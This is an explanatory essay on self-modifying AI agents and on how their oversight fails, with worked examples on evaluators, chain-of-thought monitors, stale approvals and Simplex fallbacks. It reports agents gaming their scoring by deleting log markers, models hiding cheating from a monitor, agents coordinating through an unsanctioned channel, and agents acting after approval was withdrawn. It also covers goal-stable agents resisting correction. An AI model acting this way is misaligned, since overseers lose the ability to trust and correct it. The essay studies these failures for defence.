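In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the prompt that asks for improvements, and no agent can change it. The design works for coding because getting better at coding also makes an agent better at editing itself, whereas getting better at writing poetry would not.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure editable as well. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The first meta agent receives a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left.

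The researchers tested the system on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and on writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores from five runs on tasks that the agents had not seen:

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
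| Darwin Gödel Machine with prompts that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the first meta agent doing all the editing | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers had the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them. Hyperagents did not beat the version with adapted prompts by a statistically significant margin. The results therefore support the claim that an editable procedure can replace human tailoring, but not that it does better. On Polyglot, where the older system's fixed prompt worked best, the two systems made similar gains.

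A further experiment tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general. The researchers took hyperagents from the first two tasks, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds on the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain was 0.630, compared with zero for the original meta agent. Moving only the meta agent to the new task gave 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave 0.100. During the earlier runs, the meta agents had built records of past scores and notes on what had worked. One had added a check for lopsided predictions after a version accepted 99% of papers and got 49% of decisions right, and accuracy rose to 63% after the correction.

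The agents could not change the scoring, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the choice of parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts for safety, to prevent gaming of the scores, and to keep the runs comparable. The agents worked in a sandbox without general internet access.

### An experiment that relaxed one limit

One experiment let the agents rewrite the program that chooses parents. In the other runs, an agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

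$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the agent's score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores, and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. If $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 0.3 and has no children gets 0.12, so the search gives neglected versions a try.

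In the experiment, the system began with random selection, and the most recent agent could rewrite the selection method. The average score on the two tasks was 0.428 with random selection throughout, 0.491 with editable selection, and 0.532 with the handmade formula. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with five runs per method, only a large and consistent difference could have been. In every run, the agents devised variants of a well-known search rule that gives a bonus to rarely tried options.

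This experiment does not show what would happen if agents could edit their own scoring. Choosing parents determines which agents the system builds on, but a fixed program still scored every child.

### Fixed and editable evaluators

Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed improvement procedure limits a system to what its designers thought of. Adding a second procedure to improve the first only moves the limit up a level. In their experiments, gains levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and scoring stayed the same. They propose eventually letting agents modify the evaluation too.

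The difficulty is that nobody can then tell a better agent from an easier test. Let $E(a)$ be the score that evaluator $E$ gives agent $a$. Suppose a round replaces $a$ with $a'$ and $E$ with $E'$. The change in the reported score has two parts:

$$E'(a') - E(a) = \big[E(a') - E(a)\big] + \big[E'(a') - E(a')\big].$$

The first bracket is the gain on the old test, and the second is the effect of changing the test. If the reported score rises from 40 to 60 but the new agent scores only 42 on the old test, the agent gained 2 points and the change of test added 18. The new test may be better, but these scores can't show whether it is. If the evaluator changes many times, the reported score soon means very little.

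EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues recount Schmidhuber's criticism that much of its success came from its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

A fixed evaluator can become too easy, reward a trick such as removing the log markers, or pass on a bias. In the paper-decision task, for example, the agents learn to reproduce the judgements of past reviewers, including their prejudices. People therefore need to replace evaluators from time to time. They can do this through a policy change procedure in which the agent may propose new tests but not install them. They can then score several old agents on both the old and new tests to help compare results across the change. This process makes the evaluator change more slowly than the agent does.

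### When an agent has a reason to change its goals

An agent that could edit its evaluator would not necessarily have an incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues compared three ways an idealised agent might value an action that can also change its goals.

At step $t$ the agent has a utility function $u_t$, which gives each possible history a score from 0 to 1. Let $h_k$ be the history up to step $k$, and let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, make later steps count for less. The three values are

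$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big], \quad Q^{\text{ig}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\Big], \quad Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\Big].$$

The "hedonistic" value, $Q^{\text{he}}$, measures each future step by the goals the agent will have at that point. The "ignorant" and "realistic" values both measure every step by the agent's present goals, but they use different predictions of the future. The expectation in the ignorant value, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$, is calculated as if the agent will go on making decisions as it does now. The expectation in the realistic value, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$, takes into account that a modified agent will decide differently.

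One of the paper's examples is a chess program that receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, so that no total can exceed $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and suppose that honest play earns an average of 0.6 per step, for a total of 6. After the change the program would no longer care about chess and would earn, say, 0.1 per step by its old standard. These earnings are invented, but the pattern follows from the theorems:

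| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of changing its goals | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes them | Cares only about its own survival |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps them | Resists correction |

Only the hedonistic agent has a reason to alter its goals. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent which maximises its momentary reward at every step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, has the same incentive. Hibbard had already proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent which judges changes by its present goals won't modify itself, provided it makes only changes that strictly increase its expected value. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition and showed that a realistic agent, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily, makes only changes that leave its behaviour equally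 good by its original goals.

A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original goals, because the correction is harmful by the standard of its current goals. If learning new values would change its utility function, it would also prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning them. Goal stability therefore cannot replace an overseer that the agent cannot influence and the owner can still change.

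The result also doesn't cover an agent that leaves its goals alone but falsifies the evidence of whether it has met them. The chess program could alter the board to show a win. The agent that deleted the log markers did something similar by changing the scoring program's input.

Selection can produce the hedonistic result even if no agent in the archive wants anything. If each version could supply its own evaluator, a version whose evaluator always returned full marks would score highest, and the system would choose it as a parent most often.

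### More ability under the same authority

L3M lets an agent add programs it has written but runs them only with the tokens the agent already has. This suggests a way to settle the dispute, which is to let an agent improve its abilities freely while its authority stays the same. Under this rule, the agent can edit its tools, prompts and improvement procedure, because they affect only what it can work out and propose. It should not be able to edit the scoring, because the scoring decides which versions are kept, and permission to change that is a form of authority.

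The gains in *Hyperagents* came from editing the meta agent while the scoring stayed fixed, which answers much of the objection to fixed procedures. The procedure for choosing parents is a less clear case. It uses computing time but approves nothing, so an owner could reasonably let an agent edit it within a budget.

The rule does not limit the harm that a more able agent can do with the same permissions. The office mail module is allowed to write to every listed supplier, so a much more persuasive version could talk a supplier into changing a contract without messaging anyone outside the list. A more able agent may also find gaps in a barrier that earlier versions could not, such as a flaw in a sandbox, so tests of the barrier go out of date as the agent improves. Zhang and colleagues expect their own safeguards to become less adequate in this way, and think such systems could change faster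 than people can audit them.

An owner can treat each new version as an untested agent, giving it narrower permissions than its parent until someone has retested both the agent and its sandbox. This slows the search, but the owner can run the search in a sandbox with no real suppliers and apply this process only to the versions she wants to use.

### What an undo leaves behind

Keeping old versions makes it easy to restore earlier code, but not necessarily earlier behaviour. *Layered Mutability* separates five layers of an agent that can change: the model's original training, the later training that shapes its conduct, a written description of the agent's role, the agent's memory, and any changes the agent makes to its own weights. People can easily read the written description and reverse changes to it. They can read the memory too, but cannot easily tell how strongly it affects later decisions.

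A small experiment tested what happens when someone reverses only the description. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, began with a description that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. The edited description told it to be brief and decisive. While the edited version was in force, the agent dealt with users who kept asking for speed and confidence, and it chose what to store in memory. The experimenter then restored the original description and kept the memory. A second model, GPT-4.1, rated the answers to five tasks, such as whether to release a barely tested software fix, from 1 to 7 for how strongly they showed the decisive style:

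| Condition | Decisive style | Match with the description in force |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description and memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the shift that survived the undo was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

The experiment is preliminary, with one family of models, five tasks and a model as judge. It lacks a condition in which the agent gathers the same memories under the original description, so the stored requests for speed might have made the agent more decisive even without any edit to the description. The cause makes little difference to someone trying to restore the earlier behaviour, though, because the memory kept the agent from returning to it.

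A second pilot used models from two companies, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three repetitions of each. It replaced the judge with two measures of how far each answer had shifted from the original agent's answer to the same task. The restored agents kept 78% and 80% of the shift by the more reliable measure, which compares meaning.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The memory in this pilot was a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks. The restored agents' answers differed from the original answers about as much as those of agents with the edited description and no memory. *Layered Mutability* acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate a lasting effect of the memory from the effect of putting any extra text in front of the model. Separating the two would require a comparison with unrelated filler text of the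 same length, which the paper plans to include in a larger study.

The planned study also includes a condition that restores the description and clears the memory. The companies' models store nothing between calls, so the model then receives exactly the input it had at the start. If the model and everything else are unchanged, restoring all of an agent's stored text restores its earlier behaviour, apart from random variation, but restoring only one file may not.

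Rolling back a policy in the office would therefore take more than restoring the old text. If a mistaken policy was in force for a month, the planner may have saved notes about which suppliers accept informal requests, and a sub-agent may still have instructions from that month. The owner could label each note with the policy version in force when a module wrote it, and then delete or review the notes from the withdrawn version. She would lose some useful notes, such as a supplier's preference for spreadsheets, and she could not recall messages the modules had already sent.

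A flaw in one self-modified agent can pass to its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, many later agents in the archive descended from a single successful version. If that version's editing tool had a security flaw, removing the version would leave the flaw in its descendants. The recorded ancestry would at least show which agents to check.

Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as faster and usually easier to reverse than changes to the model. A developer can restore a saved copy of the old weights, but notes or training data written by the changed model can carry its habits into the restored one. *Layered Mutability* recommends recording how an agent behaves on a fixed set of tasks and comparing its later behaviour with that baseline at intervals. The owner could repeat the comparison after a rollback to check whether the old behaviour had returned.

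### Training against a monitor

Training can also change what an overseer sees. *Layered Mutability* argues that once people watch some parts of an agent more closely than others, the watched parts become targets for optimisation. If the agent can get the same result through parts that are watched less closely, optimisation will tend to favour those parts, and this requires no intention to deceive.

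The chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while working on a problem, is a signal of this kind. A monitor can read it and flag a plan to cheat on a test. A developer might then want to lower the reward in training whenever the monitor flags something. But the model can avoid that penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan.

As an invented example, suppose cheating adds 1 to the reward and a flag from the monitor subtracts 2. The monitor flags 90% of the runs in which the model writes out its plan to cheat, and 10% of the runs in which it cheats without writing out the plan.

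| Behaviour | Average extra reward, flags not used | Average extra reward, flags penalised | Share the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Cheating with a written plan | 1 | −0.8 | 90% |
| Cheating without a written plan | 1 | 0.8 | 10% |

Without the penalty, training rewards cheating but does not reward hiding the plan, so the monitor still catches most of the cheating. Adding the penalty makes cheating without a written plan earn the most reward. Training could then remove most of the flags and leave the cheating in place, which would look like an improvement to the developer. The penalty would work as intended if the model could not cheat without writing out a plan, or if the monitor caught hidden cheating nearly as often as cheating with a written plan.

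A developer can show only the finished work to the automated graders that set the reward, so that the monitor reads a chain of thought that training has not directly pushed to look good. When the monitor flags cheating, the developer has to respond without using the flag in the reward, for example by repairing the test that made the cheating possible.

This protection is incomplete. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training on answers can change the reasoning too. A developer who discards flagged runs, or releases whichever of several models has the fewest flags, also selects for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag. Developers can't remove this selection pressure entirely, because a monitor is useless if its flags never influence a decision. But choosing among a few finished models exerts far less pressure than adjusting the weights after every flag.

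## Where modular control fails

Training can make a monitor less useful by teaching a model to hide things from it. An overseer can also fail even when nobody has trained a model against it and no module can change its authority. Modules may act through a route it doesn't check, or the facts behind an approval may change before the action happens. The overseer may also judge each step without considering the steps' combined effect, rely on false information, or stop an agent at a bad moment.

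### Routes the overseer does not check

An overseer can refuse only the actions that reach it. The office coder might affect the outside world through a network connection, a shared folder, a scheduled job, or a tool that sends error reports to its maker. Suppose an agent has 50 such routes and the designer has covered each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that every route is covered is

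$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605,$$

or about 60%. The chance depends heavily on the number of routes:

| Chance of covering each route | 10 routes | 50 routes | 200 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Gaps in different routes may not be independent, since one forgotten setting can open several routes at once. If each of the 50 routes has a 1% chance of a gap, the chance of at least one gap is between 1% and $50 \times 0.01 = 50\%$, however the gaps are related, so the chance of full coverage is between 50% and 99%. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI ran in separate sandboxes coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had sanctioned.

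The best remedy is to have fewer routes to cover. A designer can block every connection by default, open a few, and put the check where the effect happens. The office executor works this way. Only it has the mail password, so a module that finds a new way to write an email still can't send it.

An agent can still do more through the few open routes than the designer intended. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of a script that a model writes and the agent then runs as a single step. The overseer approves or refuses the script as a whole, so it may miss a forbidden action inside. A sandbox could report each request that the script makes to the operating system as a separate step, but connecting the sandbox to the overseer's policy is still an open engineering problem.

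The same paper suggests storing a digest of the agent's definition, including its prompts and tools, and comparing it with the running version at the start of each task. This detects an agent that has rewritten itself since its last task, but not one that rewrites itself during a task.

### Approvals that no longer fit the action

An approval covers a particular action under particular conditions. In Jing's gate, for example, an agent could at first change a file after someone had approved running it. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 published security advisories about similar failures in three agent products, 13 for OpenClaw and two each for Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all of these failures.

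In 12 of the advisories, the product did something that the approval did not cover, even though nothing changed between the approval and the action. OpenClaw showed the user a command without some of its arguments and then ran the full command. Claude Code users could approve a plugin at a fixed version and instead get the newest code from a branch with the same name.

In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts behind it changed. If a user approved running a script, the approval still worked after somebody rewrote the script. OpenClaw also ran a queued action even though the owner had tightened the policy while it was waiting.

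Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. The rules include only published, repaired failures, and most of the cases come from one product, so the counts of 12 and 5 don't measure how often each kind of failure happens.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorization, checks the approval at the moment the action takes lasting effect. The check has five parts, shown here with the office agent sending a statement:

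| Part | Condition | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The permission is still in force and covers this exact effect | The owner has not withdrawn her approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the permission still hold | The merchant is still on the supplier list |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps that the action needs are complete | The check of the total has finished |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The recipient and the attachment are the same |
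| Eligibility | The agent may still act by this route | Nobody has cancelled the task |

A single justification has to meet all five conditions. Suppose one person approves a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and a second person approves the change for that version but then withdraws the approval. An overseer that checked separately for an approval still in force and an approval of the current version would accept the change, although no approval in force covers version 8.

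The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers. Let $J$ be a justification and $s$ one of the conditions. The correct rule is the one on the left:

$$\exists J\; \forall s: J \text{ meets } s \qquad\text{rather than}\qquad \forall s\; \exists J: J \text{ meets } s.$$

To stop the mixing, every signed fact has to name the justification it belongs to. This form of mixing appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the 17 advisories.

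The part of the system that makes the effect permanent, such as a database or the office executor, checks the justification and makes the change in a single uninterruptible operation. This is harder when one service holds the approvals and another holds the data. The approval service then issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for the exact effect, and the data service uses it up as it writes. If the owner withdraws her approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation still works until it expires.

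Santos-Grueiro compared this arrangement with simpler checks. Each result in the table was the same in all 15 runs:

| Check before the write | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| Ticket version only | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| Reread approval and ticket, then write | Refused | Write goes through |
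| Reservation used up with the write | Refused | Refused |

### How agents respond when an approval disappears

The reservation would matter less if agents reliably noticed lost approvals. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that changed records on local services. The prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact that it depended on. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished its task through an unauthorised change, with no protective check in place:

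| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused many requests, so its results come from a selected subset.

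Notices helped every model and nearly eliminated the problem for the three strongest. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with notices, it sent the final change together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive. The status tool mainly helped GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet used it in 12. With no signal, an agent could have discovered some of the changes by rereading the records but had no way to discover others, so failures in the no-signal column don't all reflect carelessness.

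In a smaller test on three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, the owner withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma made the change anyway in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark gave each run full marks because it compares only the final database with the expected one, so choosing agents by that score would not favor those that respect withdrawn approvals.

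A separate test told the models outright that a required fact was no longer valid and asked them to proceed or stop. Qwen proceeded in 207 of the 215 cases, while Gemma and Sonnet proceeded in none. GPT proceeded in only 4, but it also stopped in all 54 cases where nothing was wrong.

The check worked better on realistic programming tasks. Agents on the OpenHands platform fixed old bugs in a software library and then published the fixes. When the publishing service did not check whether approval had been withdrawn, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live system in all 12 runs, with code that passed its tests. When the service did check, they never published to the live system, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a test area that had its own approval, as the release instructions told them to. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing.

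In some systems, even an attentive agent cannot react if the facts change while its request awaits approval. LangChain, a framework for building agents, shows the model the current records when it requests a change, waits for a person to approve the request, and then makes the change without checking the records again. In one set of tests, the owner changed the facts during that wait, and LangChain made all 28 requested changes without valid authority. An added check blocked all 28 in the matching cases. Approvals also became outdated without any outside change. All five models bundled two edits to one ticket, both approved at version 7. The first edit moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval.

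The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. It caused more trouble when many workers tried to change the same record at once. With 16 workers, only one change succeeded in each round, because the first write made the other 15 approvals out of date.

Santos-Grueiro's Lean proofs of parts of the design assume that every protected action passes through the check, that the services' reports are true, and that the policy lists every fact that matters. If the owner forgets to require that a supplier's contract is still running, the check will approve a payment under an expired contract. The tests recorded no unauthorised changes on the protected services, partly because the scoring program applied the same rule as the check.

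### Limits on each step but not on the total

Checking a single action at the right moment doesn't limit what many actions do together. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how serious this can be. Its larger engines could push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Two of these aircraft crashed after MCAS activated repeatedly, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019.

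MCAS had a limit on how far each command could move the stabilizer. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds late in development and raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the Indonesian investigators' report quoted in Bellamy (2019). The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, found that every command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its current position. The pilots could counter a command with a switch on the controls, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which issued another command five seconds later if the sensor reading was still wrong. Repeated commands could move the stabilizer so far that the pilots could not hold the nose up with the elevator, the movable surface they control directly.

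Boeing missed this in its safety analysis partly because it assessed one activation at a time. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports the Indonesian finding that Boeing rated the danger of an unwanted activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Because of that rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a flight simulator or examine repeated activations.

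Boeing's revised software can activate once each time the aircraft's nose rises too steeply, and can activate again only after the angle has returned to a low value. It also stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots still have enough elevator control. The second rule protects against a faulty signal that repeatedly falls and rises, which the first rule could count as several separate events.

An office overseer needs the same kind of rule. If it allows refunds of up to €100 each, it allows €4,000 in forty refunds. To limit the total, the overseer keeps a running sum $S$ and allows a new refund $r$ only if

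$$S + r \leq L,$$

where $L$ is the limit for the day. It has to check and update the sum in one operation. Otherwise, two requests for €40 that arrive together when $S = 950$ and $L = 1000$ could each pass, and the total would reach €1,030.

A daily limit on total refunds still allows a patient attacker to take slightly less than the limit every day. A monthly limit stops this sooner, but a legitimate rush of refunds early in the month may use it up and block ordinary refunds for weeks. The owner also has to limit the right things, because a cap on refunds does not restrict discounts or free replacements, which can cost the firm as much.

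### Permitted steps that combine into a forbidden result

Different kinds of action can also cause harm in combination. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of a bank with an advisory desk and a trading desk. Advisers know about planned deals before the public does, so the bank forbids them to share that information with the traders. Suppose an adviser's agent reads about a pending deal and then asks the trading desk's agent to do some analysis. Their exchange can carry information across the barrier between the desks in either direction, but if each agent acts within its own permissions, an overseer that judges them separately will find no violation.

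The paper therefore makes each policy a function of what has already happened. Let $a$ be the agent, $P$ the steps it has taken so far, $s$ the step it proposes, and $\Sigma$ a shared record of relevant facts about all the agents. Policy $j$ gives the probability that the proposed step would break it:

$$\pi_j(a, P, s, \Sigma) \in [0,1].$$

For the bank, $\Sigma$ records that the adviser's agent has read about the deal. When that agent proposes to contact the trading desk, the policy returns 1 and the overseer can block the request. Ordinary access control is the special case in which the policy uses only the agent and the type of step. Another policy scores any message leaving the company by dividing the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has read by the top of the scale. If the most sensitive file the agent has read is at level 3 of 5, the message scores 0.6.

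For most policies, the overseer can keep a short summary of the history, such as the highest sensitivity level reached and whether a person has approved the task. It updates this summary as the agent works, so it doesn't need to reread the whole history before each step.

These rules are hard to set well. In the office, a simple policy might forbid any message to an outsider after a module has read the accounts. But the March job requires that sequence, because the coder builds the statements from the accounts and the mail module sends them to suppliers. The owner would need an exception for statements, and an attacker could try to hide other data inside one.

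Adding policies also makes refusals more likely. The paper combines the separate scores into the chance that a step breaks at least one policy:

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j).$$

If 20 policies each give a harmless-looking step a score of 0.05, the combined score is $v = 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. An overseer that blocks anything above 0.5 would block the step, although no single policy scored it above 0.05. The formula also treats the policies as independent, which overstates the risk when several of them respond to the same fact. The paper recommends running new policies without enforcement at first and checking what they would have blocked.

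The shared record can be slightly out of date when many agents work at once, so one agent might cross the barrier before the record shows what another has read. An agent's behaviour can also drift through steps that each score too low to be stopped. An agent with a long memory might learn which sequences stay below the threshold, although the paper considers this unlikely for current agents. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It describes a product from Kyvvu, where two of its three writers work. The product's scores indicate how serious a concern is and are not measured probabilities.

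### Information from the modules under review

An overseer can apply a good policy correctly to false information. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the air met the wing. According to the FAA, the sensor on the aircraft that crashed in Indonesia was a replacement miscalibrated during an earlier repair. MCAS therefore responded as designed to a steep climb that was not happening. The Congressional Research Service (2020) adds that neither of the crashed aircraft had an indicator to warn the pilots that the sensor might have failed.

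In an agent, the module under review may supply the information the overseer uses to make its decision. Suppose the planner's request form has a field for "supplier confirmed by phone", and the overseer allows a new address when the field contains "yes". The planner can't edit the policy, but it can meet the condition by writing "yes" even if no one has phoned the supplier.

Santos-Grueiro's design takes each fact from the service responsible for it. The agent may pass along the name of a justification, but it can't supply or change the facts in it. In tests on three services, a check that looked only at the data accepted a forged claim every time, while the services that verified signatures refused all the forgeries. In the office, the bookkeeper would record the phone call in a file that the planner can't write to.

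A signature proves where a fact came from, but not that it is true, since the bookkeeper might have phoned the wrong firm. A second source helps if it fails for different reasons, which is why the revised MCAS uses both of the aircraft's sensors. Sources that share a cause of error help less, as do reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes. Some information has no independent source. If the coder writes both a program and its description, the overseer has to examine or test the program to check the description.

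### Reviewers with too little time

When an overseer can't settle a question, it often asks a person. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives three reasons why this fails as a general solution. Large numbers of agents produce more requests than people can read carefully. A violation may already have happened in the steps before the request. And someone can manipulate an agent through a series of harmless-looking steps, so that the final request for approval looks reasonable too.

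One reviewer may receive more approval requests than she can check carefully. In a hypothetical system where 40 agents each ask for approval six times an hour, she receives 240 requests an hour. If a careful check takes a minute, she can check 60 of them, so a bad request has a 25% chance of being checked if she picks at random. If she divides her time equally instead, each request gets 15 seconds.

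The paper's remedy is to let a policy decide which requests need a person and what that person should see. Suppose a filter forwards 60 requests an hour, including 90% of the bad ones. If the reviewer catches 80% of the bad requests she reads carefully, she stops $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$ of all bad requests, compared with $0.25 \times 0.8 = 20\%$ when she reads a random quarter of requests.

The result now depends on the filter, and the reviewer doesn't see the 10% of bad requests that it misses. She can estimate the filter's errors by checking a random sample of the requests it didn't send her, but bad requests may be so rare that even a large sample contains none.

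Urgency makes review even harder. When Boeing certified MCAS, it followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in the aircraft's flight within three seconds. In the accidents, a failed sensor set off several warnings at once, and the crews could not manage both these and the stabilizer.

The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the captain's sense of panic and his difficulty communicating over the noise of a warning device. He flipped the switches that cut off the automatic movement but didn't mention this in his report to the engineers, so the next crew didn't learn about the step that had saved the flight.

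After the accidents, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. An agent's designer can follow the same principle by making the overseer block an action until a person answers. A late answer then delays the action instead of letting it go ahead unauthorised. This is acceptable only if waiting is safe.

### When stopping is unsafe

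Overseers usually refuse by default, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends refusal even when the overseer breaks down, where regulators require guarantees. This default works if nothing bad happens while the agent is idle. But an agent, like an aircraft in flight, can reach a point where stopping is worse than continuing.

Control engineers have a method for such systems, called the Simplex architecture. Sha (2001) described the idea behind it as "using simplicity to control complexity". The architecture combines a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally runs the system, while a small decision program monitors it and switches to the simple one when necessary.

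*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the general idea with sorting. Suppose an unverified program sorts lists quickly, and a verified one sorts them slowly. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The system always sorts correctly, even if the fast program is faulty.

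In sorting, the overseer can check the answer before anyone uses it. A flight controller's command is harder to judge, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the best one. Sha's rule is to reject any command from the complex controller that might lead to instability and accept its other commands.

The decision program therefore needs to know from which states the simple controller can still recover. Let $R$ be the set of those states, $x$ the current state, $u$ the proposed command, and $\text{Reach}(x,u)$ every state the system might enter before the next decision. The overseer allows the command only if

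$$\text{Reach}(x,u) \subseteq R.$$

Otherwise it switches to the simple controller, which can still keep the system safe because the system hasn't yet left $R$.

Suppose a car is moving towards a wall at 10 metres per second. The simple controller only brakes, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second, so the car needs $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ metres to stop. The overseer chooses between controllers every 0.1 seconds, and in that time the complex controller could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. The car would then travel 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 metres per second, from which it needs 10.4 metres to stop. The overseer therefore has to switch to the simple controller once the wall is about 11.4 metres away. If it waited until the wall was 5 metres away, it could still switch, but the car would crash.

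For real systems, finding $R$ takes much of the effort. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Islam, Murthy and colleagues call this a key step and find such a region with a type of mathematical safety proof. Their decision program switches when the system might leave the region within one decision period.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses simpler rules from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify in such a design. First, faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the decision program, which is a form of the separation between overseer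 and module. Second, the simple controller must run in time. Third, it must work correctly despite the faults that the engineers planned for.

The 737 MAX shows why the takeover has to come early enough. On the flight before the Indonesian crash, the crew cut off the automatic stabilizer movement and adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. On the Ethiopian flight, according to preliminary findings that KNKT reproduces, the crew also cut off the automatic movement but found that manual adjustment was not working. Boeing's new limit on total automatic movement resembles Sha's rule because it keeps the aircraft in a state the pilots can still control.

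Office and coding agents have no equations like those that describe a car. Suppose the coder is moving customer records into a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If the overseer stops it halfway, neither database is complete. Similarly, if an agent replacing a password cancels the old one before installing the new one, stopping it between those steps locks everybody out. Each step may have looked acceptable when the overseer allowed it.

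The owner can apply Sha's rule to particular operations by arranging the steps so that the system can always be restored. The coder first copies all the records, and a separate program checks the copy. The office then switches to the new database, and the coder may delete the old one only after somebody has tested restoring it from a backup. The simple controller is a short restoration program that the coder can't edit. The overseer can stop the coder and run that program at any point.

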